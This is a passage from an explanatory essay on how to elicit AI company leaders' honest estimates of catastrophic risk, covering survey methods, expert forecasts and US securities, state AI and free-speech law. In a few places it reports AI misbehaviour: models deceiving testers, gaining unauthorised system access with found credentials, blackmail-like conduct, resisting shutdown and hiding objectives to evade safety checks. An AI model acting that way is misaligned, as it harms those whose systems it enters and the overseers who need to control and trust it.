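If 40% say yes when people typically predicted 25%, each yes scores ln(40/25), or 0.47. Each no scores ln(60/75), or −0.22.

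This favours honesty because people treat their own opinion as weak evidence of what others think. A worried engineer assumes that worry is fairly common and that unworried colleagues will underestimate it, so she expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. An unworried engineer reasons the same way about "no", so each expects the honest answer to score best.

Prelec's proof requires a large group whose members start from similar assumptions and expect one another to be honest. The heads of half a dozen rival companies are too few, and they could agree on their answers beforehand. The reward would also have to outweigh anything else they could gain or lose by their answers. The method is better suited to a company's staff.

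*Reciprocal scoring* is simpler. An organiser randomly divides forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pays the members of each for predicting the other group's forecast. If everyone expects the other group to think carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which some people simply gave their views, some earned money under a proper scoring rule, and some earned money for matching a separate group of superforecasters. The third group was significantly more accurate than the first and slightly less accurate than the second, though the difference from the second could easily have been chance.

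Reciprocal scoring has a serious flaw when used with AI leaders, because it gives people no reason to reveal what only they know, which is the information outsiders most want from these leaders. Suppose a chief executive has seen an unreleased model deceive its testers and now puts the risk at 30%. If she expects the other group, which doesn't know about the deception, to say 5%, she scores best by also saying 5%.

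### Asking about views that people hide

People may hide a view that others find shameful, such as support for AI succession. *Randomised response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects them by adding randomness to their answers. In one version, each person privately tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Would it be acceptable if AI replaced humanity and no humans survived?" Anyone who gets heads says yes whatever they believe, while everyone else answers truthfully.

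If *t* is the true share who find it acceptable, the share saying yes should be ½ + ½*t*. If 55% say yes, then *t* is 10%. Nobody can tell which people hold the view. Of every 100 people, 55 say yes but only ten of those hold it, so someone who said yes has an 82% chance of not holding it.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the 10% is about six percentage points either way. The surveyor would need eleven times as many people to match the precision of a direct question that everyone answered honestly. With 100 respondents, the margin is nearly 20 points, which makes the answer useless. Randomised response can't reveal what a handful of chief executives want, though it could work for thousands of employees.

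The method also fails if people refuse to answer as the coin toss requires. Of 1,000 respondents, about 500 should get heads and be told to say yes. If 50 of them couldn't bring themselves to endorse the end of humanity, the share saying yes would fall from 55% to 50% and the estimate from 10% to zero.

### What AI researchers expect

Researchers and independent forecasters have less to gain from any particular answer than the head of an AI company does. Their estimates show whether the leaders' figures are unusual, although most surveys of these two groups have used none of the methods above.

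The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. Its 2023 survey had answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading conferences and journals. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The question set no date and combined extinction with a disaster that people might survive. In the 2024 survey, more than half answered at least 10%, so either researchers had become more worried or a more worried group had replied.

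Survey results depend heavily on who replies. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people to take part in 2023. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed a doomer's point of view, according to *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* in Scientific American. If many sceptics did the same, the median is too high. By contrast, people who had chosen to attend a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began.

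O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided probabilities altogether. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take part and analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of those who answered named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use and 8.8% misinformation. Another 4% were most worried about alignment and control. The 3% was much the same in universities and in industry, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

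O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as correcting the focus on extinction. The figure is good evidence of researchers' priorities, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts median. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The responses also predate the models that alarmed Amodei. In November 2026 Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People could reach that view on policy from many different estimates of the risk.

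Expertise in building AI may not help much with estimating catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many skilled AI researchers knew little of the main ideas in AI safety. Researchers who know more about these ideas may give better-informed estimates, or they may have read about the subject because they were already worried.

### What forecasters expect

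The newest detailed estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts (including computer scientists and economists), superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its design. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Panellists answered separately for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The institute gave these median expert answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

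| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarised this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, although both figures are small. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert also put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 at 15%, so in that scenario these experts see AI as the largest single danger of the century.

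The experts' estimates are still much lower than some from inside the companies. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert's estimate for a far smaller disaster by 2050 is less than half of Hubinger's estimate for extinction within a decade. Musk's 10–20% for annihilation within five to ten years is similarly far above the experts' estimates. Amodei's 25% covers too broad a range of disasters to compare this way.

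Turning the two scenarios into one overall risk requires the probability of each. In an earlier survey, the institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for 2030, then mistakenly reported the answers as probabilities that the scenario would happen. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why the two differ. Someone might be 70% confident of slow progress and still expect nearly the whole panel to choose the same scenario once 2030 arrives. The institute has since corrected its wording.

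Forecasters disagree far more than the medians suggest. The institute brought together 22 people on opposite sides of the argument. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that the worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Leaders' estimates of 10–25% are thus close to those of one informed group and about a hundred times higher than those of another.

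### What company staff believe

Employees see unreleased models and have less influence over their company's share price than its chief executive does. Several have published estimates. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. But people who volunteer a number are probably more worried than those who don't.

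The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* has the same limitation. Its signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, agreed there was "a real risk" of AI development outrunning people's ability to understand or control it. The letter gives no probability, and employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen it.

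Private interviews suggest that staff at the leading AI companies hold a wide range of views. Qureshi describes long, off-the-record conversations with researchers there. Their motives included real optimism, a belief that the technology is coming regardless, and a wish to build a worthy successor to humanity. Such interviews can show that a view exists but not how common it is.

No frontier AI company appears to have published a representative survey of its staff on these questions. An outside pollster could run one by inviting every employee to take part. It could ask about extinction anonymously and use randomised response for succession. Comparing senior and junior staff would test Marks's remark that more senior people at Anthropic are more concerned. It would also help to test Coxon's charge that executives understate their fears in public. If most senior staff gave an anonymous estimate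 above 20% while their chief executive called the risk very low, the board would have good reason to ask him to explain the difference.

### Oaths and standard questions

Sworn testimony adds a penalty for lying and a chance to ask follow-up questions. It works best on questions of fact. If a leader testifies that the risk is 2%, a lie would be hard to prove because nobody else can observe the belief. But a senator could ask whether the leader has ever given the board a different figure, or what the staff said when the company surveyed them. Documents and other witnesses can contradict those answers, as happened when Musk's lawyer read Brockman's diary to him. Putting witnesses under oath doesn't help if they have never formed an estimate.

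A standard questionnaire would keep leaders from choosing which topics to address. The Future of Life Institute already collects their public statements for its ratings. Its *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) compares Altman's 2023 request for federal licensing with his 2025 testimony that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The comparison shows that his position on regulation changed, but it can't provide a risk estimate that he never gave.

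If every leader answered the Forecasting Research Institute's question about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, readers could compare the answers directly with the experts' medians. If the wording stayed the same, they could also see changes from year to year. The format of the question can also greatly affect the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) cites a finding that people's estimates of extinction risk fell about 750,000-fold when researchers asked for odds of "1 in X" instead of a percentage. A leader should therefore answer in both forms and explain any mismatch.

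The questions need testing too. Before surveying 272 experts on AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested its questionnaire on six people, who thought aloud as they completed it, and then revised its definitions of severity. A similar trial could show whether chief executives and the public understand "humanity survives" in the same way. The questionnaire should also ask for near-term forecasts, precise views on succession, and the reasons behind each answer. A leader who has never thought about the subject can copy a rival's number but will find it harder to defend.

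## Legal liability for statements about catastrophic risk

In the United States, lying about the chance of an AI catastrophe is usually legal. A leader who privately puts the risk at 20% can tell a podcast audience that it is 1%, and listeners will rarely have grounds to sue. If the leader's company sells shares, however, investors can recover money they lost through false statements. A few states also regulate what AI companies say about catastrophic risk. Plaintiffs in other kinds of lawsuits can use a leader's statements as evidence.

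### Who answers for a registration statement

Before a company sells shares to the US public, it must file a *registration statement* with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. An American company selling shares for the first time normally uses Form S-1. The main part of the form is the prospectus, which includes the *risk factors*, things that could harm the company or the value of its shares. SEC rules require a company to describe the important risks, but not to say how likely they are.

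Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue if the company's registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. The possible defendants include the company, every director, the banks that underwrote the sale and everyone who signed the document, which the chief executive must do.

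The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, so buyers don't need to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly and had good reason to believe the document was accurate. The State of AI observed in September 2026, about three weeks before Anthropic was expected to file, that the company had faced unusually few consequences for discussing existential risk. Discussing it in a signed prospectus exposes the company to greater liability.

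A fact is *material* if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When an event may never happen, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts should weigh its probability against its size. By that standard even a small risk of extinction seems material, since a 1% chance of wiping out a company worth $2 trillion is an expected loss of $20 billion.

Extinction would destroy every investment, so shareholders could not avoid the loss by buying different shares. They have more reason to care how a leader's belief about the risk will affect the leader's decisions. A chief executive who puts the risk at 20% is more likely than one who puts it at 1% to cancel a profitable model, or to support a law that would stop the company from training the next one.

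Interviews and social media posts fall under a different rule, Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud. It applies to false statements made anywhere in connection with buying or selling shares. Investors who sue under it must prove that the speaker meant to deceive them or was reckless, and that they relied on the statement. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence breaks the rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something else the speaker said misleading.

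### When an opinion counts as false

"We believe the risk is remote" is an opinion, and the leading case on opinions in registration statements is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued.

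Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still make a company liable in three ways:

- **Insincerity.** The speaker doesn't hold the opinion.
- **A false fact inside the opinion.** Kagan imagined a chief executive who believes her company's televisions have the sharpest picture because they use a patented technology that competitors lack. If the competitors have it too, she has misstated a fact, however sincere she is.
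- **A missing basis.** Someone who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will assume that the company has looked into the matter. The sentence misleads if the company never asked a lawyer, or if its lawyers advised the opposite.

Kagan limited the last of these. Investors know that people inside a company disagree, so the company needn't report one junior lawyer's doubts. Judges must also read an opinion together with the hedges and warnings around it.

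A chief executive might sign a registration statement that says "We believe the risk that our technology will cause human extinction is remote" six months after estimating that risk at 20% in a message to a colleague.

A probability is hard to use against the person who wrote it if it doesn't specify an event, a time span or conditions. The chief executive's message looks like proof of insincerity because it put the risk at one in five, while the filing called it remote, which US accounting rules define as having only a slight chance of happening. But she could reply that she meant the risk from every company's AI over a century, while the filing concerned only her own company's technology. She could also say that she had changed her mind, or that "we" in the filing meant the company and her fellow directors really did think the risk remote.

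Investors might lose even if an AI company's chief executive admitted that she had lied when she called the risk of extinction remote. Kagan wrote in a footnote that the chief executive in her example, who boasted about her company's televisions, would not be liable if she disbelieved the boast but it happened to be true. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has since required investors who allege an insincere opinion to show also that the opinion was objectively untrue. Investors would therefore have to prove that the risk of extinction was not remote. Each side could find respectable experts to support it, since the estimates of the two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's study differed more than a hundredfold.

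Investors would do better to ask what the company knew, which documents can establish. The table shows how Kagan's reasoning applies to some variations on the example.

| What investors discover | Likely result |
|---|---|
| One engineer had told the board that the risk was 20% | Not misleading, since investors expect some disagreement |
| Nobody at the company had ever assessed the risk | Probably misleading, since "we believe" implies some inquiry |
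| The company's own safety team had estimated 20% in a formal report to the board | Probably misleading |
| The filing said the risk was remote "because our models have never deceived their testers", and they had | A false fact, whatever the chief executive believed |
| The chief executive had given her 20% estimate on television | Weak case, since the market already knew |

A successful claim might still recover little money. Suppose an investor buys shares at the offering price of $100, and they fall to $80 after a newspaper publishes the chief executive's message. If the company can show that $15 of the fall came from a slump in all technology shares, the investor recovers $5 a share. If the price doesn't fall, the investor recovers nothing.

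Lawyers can avoid most of these problems by deleting "remote" and writing that AI "could" cause a catastrophe. Risk factors are supposed to inform investors, but as Wang (2026) explained for Reuters, they also shield companies from later liability. A company therefore has the same reason to include a warning whether its managers put the risk at 1% or 25%. Writing "could" is mainly dangerous when the event may already have happened. The Ninth Circuit let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook because each had described as hypothetical a kind of data problem it had already had.

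### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the prospectus's most widely reported sentence at length. In it, Anthropic tells investors that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers fail to use appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. According to the sentence, the danger is greatest if people misuse or weaponise the systems, or if the systems are replicated or operate with a high degree of autonomy.

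The sentence gives no probability or date and does not say whether Anthropic shares the concerns. Investors would find the statement almost impossible to prove false, because people at Anthropic have raised these concerns, including Hubinger, who did so publicly less than seven weeks earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, set Amodei's own estimate beside the warning, but that figure comes from his interviews.

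In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry, reads the filing closely and complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it plays down the danger "quite a lot". He is right about the grammar, but cautious lawyers would have written much the same sentence whether Anthropic's managers were terrified or only a little worried, so it is weak evidence of how worried they are.

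Elsewhere, Anthropic reports incidents that have already happened, which are more informative. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected further credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist shutdown.

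Other passages explain why the company may find such behaviour harder to detect. Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research. If they were misaligned, they could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Nolan reports that the models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, such as by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The company concedes that people have already got past its safeguards against misuse, and that its most capable models could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons.

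The risk section fills more than 90 pages, about a third of the document. Mills compares its 69,800 words with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Its length is a poor measure of candour, because much of the section covers ordinary but very large business risks, such as Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power whether or not customers want it. Mowshowitz also found a good deal of repetition.

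Anthropic also acknowledges that its commercial and safety aims conflict. Its success depends on having the best models, but their capabilities may advance faster than it can develop, test and introduce safety measures. Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but expected any broader slowdown to cover the whole industry. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for its rivals. The delay went further than his reading had led him to expect, which makes it slightly better evidence of Amodei's concern.

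Finally, the company warns investors that its candour carries risks. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes it as saying that its positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Chakravorti noticed its warning that opponents might use its statements against it in court, which proved accurate 17 days after publication.

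### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, filed a registration statement earlier in 2026. Moneywise's *SpaceX's IPO filing has a whopping 38 pages of risk factors* counted less than half as many pages of risks as in Anthropic's filing. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its registration statement, describes the legal risks of its AI products mainly in terms of regulators, lawsuits and lost customers. It mentions deepfakes, defamation, bias, privacy and "AI deception". It warns that features such as an "Unhinged" voice mode could attract investigations, and it discloses inquiries into allegations that people used SpaceX's products to make sexualised images of children.

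Musk's public estimates of catastrophic risk are about as high as Amodei's, so the leaders' stated views don't explain the two companies' different emphasis. An investor would have a weak claim that SpaceX should have said more about Musk's fears, because he has already described them on podcasts, to senators and to a federal jury.

SpaceX's bylaws also require arbitration for certain shareholder claims, which the company warns could limit shareholders' ability to pursue them. Arbitrators usually hear evidence in private, so the public would learn less about what the leaders had written to one another if a case went to arbitration.

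OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). SEC rules let a company keep its draft filing private until about two weeks before it starts pitching the offering to investors. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders can't compare Altman's description of the odds as "very low" with a document he had to sign.

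### California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) applies even when nobody is selling shares. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

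The act's definition of catastrophic risk is far broader than extinction in one way. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. But the incident has to take one of a few forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
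- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

In California, a company has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company could therefore face a penalty if its chief executive sincerely but unreasonably said that its model could never help anyone make a weapon. Under *Omnicare*, by contrast, a sincere opinion with no false facts or misleading omissions does not create liability, even if it is unreasonable.

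Only the state attorney general can enforce the rule. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million. The ban also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty applies only to *large* ones, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it, and a negligible share for the companies whose leaders feature in most arguments about p(doom).

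The attorney general wouldn't need to find an investor who had lost money, so the chief executive who called the risk of extinction "remote" would be more exposed to liability here than under Section 11. Her private estimate of 20% would be good evidence that she wasn't acting in good faith. She could still argue that the risk really was remote, so she had said nothing false. The attorney general could answer that her statement misled people about what the company had concluded from its own work. No court appears to have decided between such arguments.

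The act probably doesn't cover most of what leaders say about extinction, because it applies to risk from the developer's own frontier models, while reporters usually ask about AI in general. When Altman called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low", he wasn't obviously describing any model that OpenAI had trained. The act also doesn't cover preferences, so a successionist could falsely claim to be loyal to humanity without violating it.

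The rule is largely untested. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the act by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published safety framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. The attorney general doesn't appear to have penalised anyone for a false statement about catastrophic risk.

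### Whether the rule rewards silence

Critics of laws like SB 53 can argue that these laws punish leaders who try to inform the public but not those who stay silent, because a company that says nothing can't make a false statement.

The act largely answers this objection for the companies' own risk assessments, because a company that knew its model could help build a weapon couldn't simply keep quiet about it. Large developers have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise the assessments they made under it when they release a new frontier model. They also have to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Employees who work on the most serious safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and the company can't lawfully punish them for it.

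The objection is stronger for personal forecasts, which the act doesn't require from anyone. A lawyer preparing a chief executive for an interview would see some legal risk in answering "about 5%" and none in "I don't know." Even so, the risk is small. If there were a 10% chance that the attorney general would challenge an honest estimate and win the maximum penalty, the expected cost would be $100,000, less than a large company might spend preparing for the interview. An honest estimate with published reasons would also usually qualify for the good-faith defence.

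The rule also applies to exaggeration. If a company announced that its new model might escape and kill thousands of people, but its own tests showed that it could not, the announcement would be as false as an empty reassurance. Critics who think warnings are a sales technique could therefore ask the attorney general to enforce the law, provided the warning concerned a particular company's models.

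### New York's RAISE Act

New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in 2025 forbade large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in or about the safety documents it required. That was narrower than California's rule because it tied the ban to those documents and required proof of knowledge.

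Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. Under the agreement, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and violations include false statements. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet had to defend a statement under it. SpaceX lists the New York and California laws among the rules that could raise its costs or delay its products.

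### Lawsuits that quote leaders' warnings

AI leaders have so far faced more trouble for alarming statements than for reassuring ones. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

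A chief executive's public warnings about catastrophic risk are useful to plaintiffs because the company can't use the hearsay rule to keep them out of court. They also help to show what the company knew. In a negligence case, for example, a jury asks what harm a careful company would have foreseen, and a company whose leader had publicly predicted the harm would struggle to claim that nobody foresaw it. California juries can add punitive damages if a company consciously disregarded people's safety.

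The non-profits still have a hard case. Under California's main statute on unfair business practices, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The state's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations to show in 2023, when it held that the staff time a medical association had spent responding to an insurer's policy could count as such a loss. But a leader's statement that AI might one day kill everyone doesn't prove that a particular model is dangerous now, and even Hubinger called the risk from existing models low.

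Saying less in public might not have kept a company out of the case. The non-profits sued Meta even though its leaders had not signed the 2023 statement on extinction and Zuckerberg had played down the danger. A company that hides its fears may also end up worse off, because plaintiffs can demand its internal messages. If its leaders privately estimated the risk at 20% while reassuring the public, the company would look as if it had concealed the danger. If it had published that estimate, it could at least say it had warned people.

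In the antitrust suit that chatbot subscribers brought in September 2026, by contrast, the statements themselves are the alleged offence. The subscribers did not sue Meta, whose leader was not among the four who had endorsed a slower pace.

The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and plaintiffs who prove one can collect three times their losses. A company may decide on its own to slow down, even if it does so after seeing its rivals slow down. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour by competitors. The subscribers can point to how quickly Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay. The companies can answer that endorsing an essay isn't a contract, and that they hadn't settled what "slow" meant.

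The antitrust risk depends on what a leader says. A forecast such as "I think the risk is 20%" is fairly safe because it doesn't propose an agreement with competitors. Asking Congress to slow everyone down is also fairly safe, because antitrust law has allowed competitors to lobby together for restrictive laws since a 1961 Supreme Court decision. The riskiest statement, and the kind most likely to help companies coordinate, is "We will slow down if our competitors do." Trazzi went on hunger strike to get a similar pledge from Hassabis. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

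### Whether the government can make leaders state their beliefs

The law lets leaders keep their forecasts to themselves, but a legislature might try to make them disclose those forecasts. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that forbid it. Under *Zauderer* (1985), judges are fairly tolerant when a state makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. For most other compelled speech, they apply *strict scrutiny*, a test that few laws survive. It requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and burdens speech no more than necessary.

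The most relevant ruling is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (September 2024). California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. Musk's company X challenged the law. The Ninth Circuit held that the reports would force companies to take positions on contested political questions, applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional. The court thought California could have required companies to disclose their policies without making them report on those categories. In a settlement in February 2025, the state agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

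Two other Ninth Circuit rulings involve requirements that more closely resemble a question about p(doom). In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, three weeks before the *X Corp.* decision, the court considered a law that required online companies to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. It held that this requirement compelled companies to give opinions about potential harm and was probably unconstitutional. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), it held that California couldn't make sellers of the weedkiller glyphosate warn that it was known to cause cancer, because most regulators disagreed. The warning that Callender wanted on every Anthropic product, "AI might kill everyone", would face the same problem if a state required it.

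The court has remained wary of compelled statements about risk. In November 2025, while considering an appeal, it temporarily blocked a California law requiring large companies to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change.

Under these rulings, a law requiring each chief executive to publish a probability of extinction would probably fail, and a law requiring them to say whether they want humanity to survive would be even more likely to fail. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a state couldn't make schoolchildren salute the flag, and that officials may not force citizens to profess a belief on any matter of opinion. The government can't easily avoid this limit by attaching conditions to funding. In 2013 the Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal funds to fight AIDS had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, so a rule that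 AI companies receiving research grants had to endorse human survival would be vulnerable too.

A disclosure law is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it covers facts rather than opinions. A legislature could require a company to disclose whether it has surveyed its staff about extinction, what the survey found and whether anyone gave the board a written estimate of the risk. These questions concern documents and events, although a company could still argue that the subject is too controversial for the more tolerant standard to apply. The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments that SB 53 requires are a mixed case, because they describe work a company has done but also convey its judgement about a disputed danger, as the reports in *NetChoice* did.

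A congressional committee investigating a proposed law can subpoena chief executives and question them under oath about what their companies' own studies concluded. The First Amendment gives witnesses some protection against questions about their beliefs. In cases from the 1950s, when committees were investigating suspected communists, courts weighed that protection against Congress's need for information. A senator considering an AI safety bill would have a much better reason to ask witnesses about the danger of AI than about their loyalty to humanity.

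The First Amendment doesn't restrict private parties, so an insurer could refuse to cover an AI company until its chief executive gave written estimates for several kinds of disaster, and could try to cancel the policy if it later found that an answer was a lie. According to Nolan, Anthropic says in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole industry. Insurers asked to cover even part of such a loss have both a reason and the power to demand those estimates.

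## Promises to benefit humanity in company charters

US courts are reluctant to make leaders state their beliefs, but they can sometimes make a company keep a promise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all promised to benefit humanity, in terms that *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) calls remarkably similar. Whether anyone can enforce each promise depends largely on the kind of document it appears in, which differs between the companies.

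A *charter commitment* is a written statement of purpose, in a charter or certificate of incorporation, that an organisation will benefit humanity. Founders file a certificate of incorporation with a state to create a company. Lawyers often call this certificate a charter, but OpenAI's Charter is a page on its website.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

When it launched as a non-profit, OpenAI (2015) said it would develop AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". The announcement on its website now says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but the original ended with "as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the press release with those words on the day it appeared, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted them from OpenAI's website. A copy-editor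 may have removed "safely" just to tidy the sentence, but the page still has its 2015 date and no note of the change.

The non-profit's legal purpose was narrower at first. Its original certificate of incorporation, included in its registration as a California charity (OpenAI, 2017), committed it to funding AI research and sharing the technology openly "when applicable". OpenAI later amended the certificate. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, the non-profit's purpose is now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and it may not pursue anyone's private gain.

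OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and made two unusual promises. The first was "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A *fiduciary duty* is a legal obligation to act loyally for someone else, such as a trustee's duty to a child whose money she manages. If the trustee steals the money, a guardian can sue her on the child's behalf. Humanity has no guardian who could sue OpenAI, and publishing the promise on a website doesn't give people the right to sue either.

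OpenAI's second promise was to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If Anthropic announced that it had a 60% chance of building AGI by the end of 2028, OpenAI could reply that the estimate was too high, that Anthropic did not share its values, or that OpenAI would get there sooner. Because OpenAI judges all three points itself, a leader who distrusts every rival would never have to stop competing.

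*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission but omits both promises. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The Charter remains public because OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep publishing it.

OpenAI also describes its mission in annual tax filings. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the latest version drops "safely", where earlier filings described AI that "safely benefits humanity". A summary on a tax form doesn't amend the company's certificate of incorporation, though critics took the change as OpenAI removing safety from its mission. When Delaware's attorney general approved the restructuring, Delaware News (2025) still described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.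 The new summary is better evidence of what OpenAI's managers want to emphasise than of their legal obligations.

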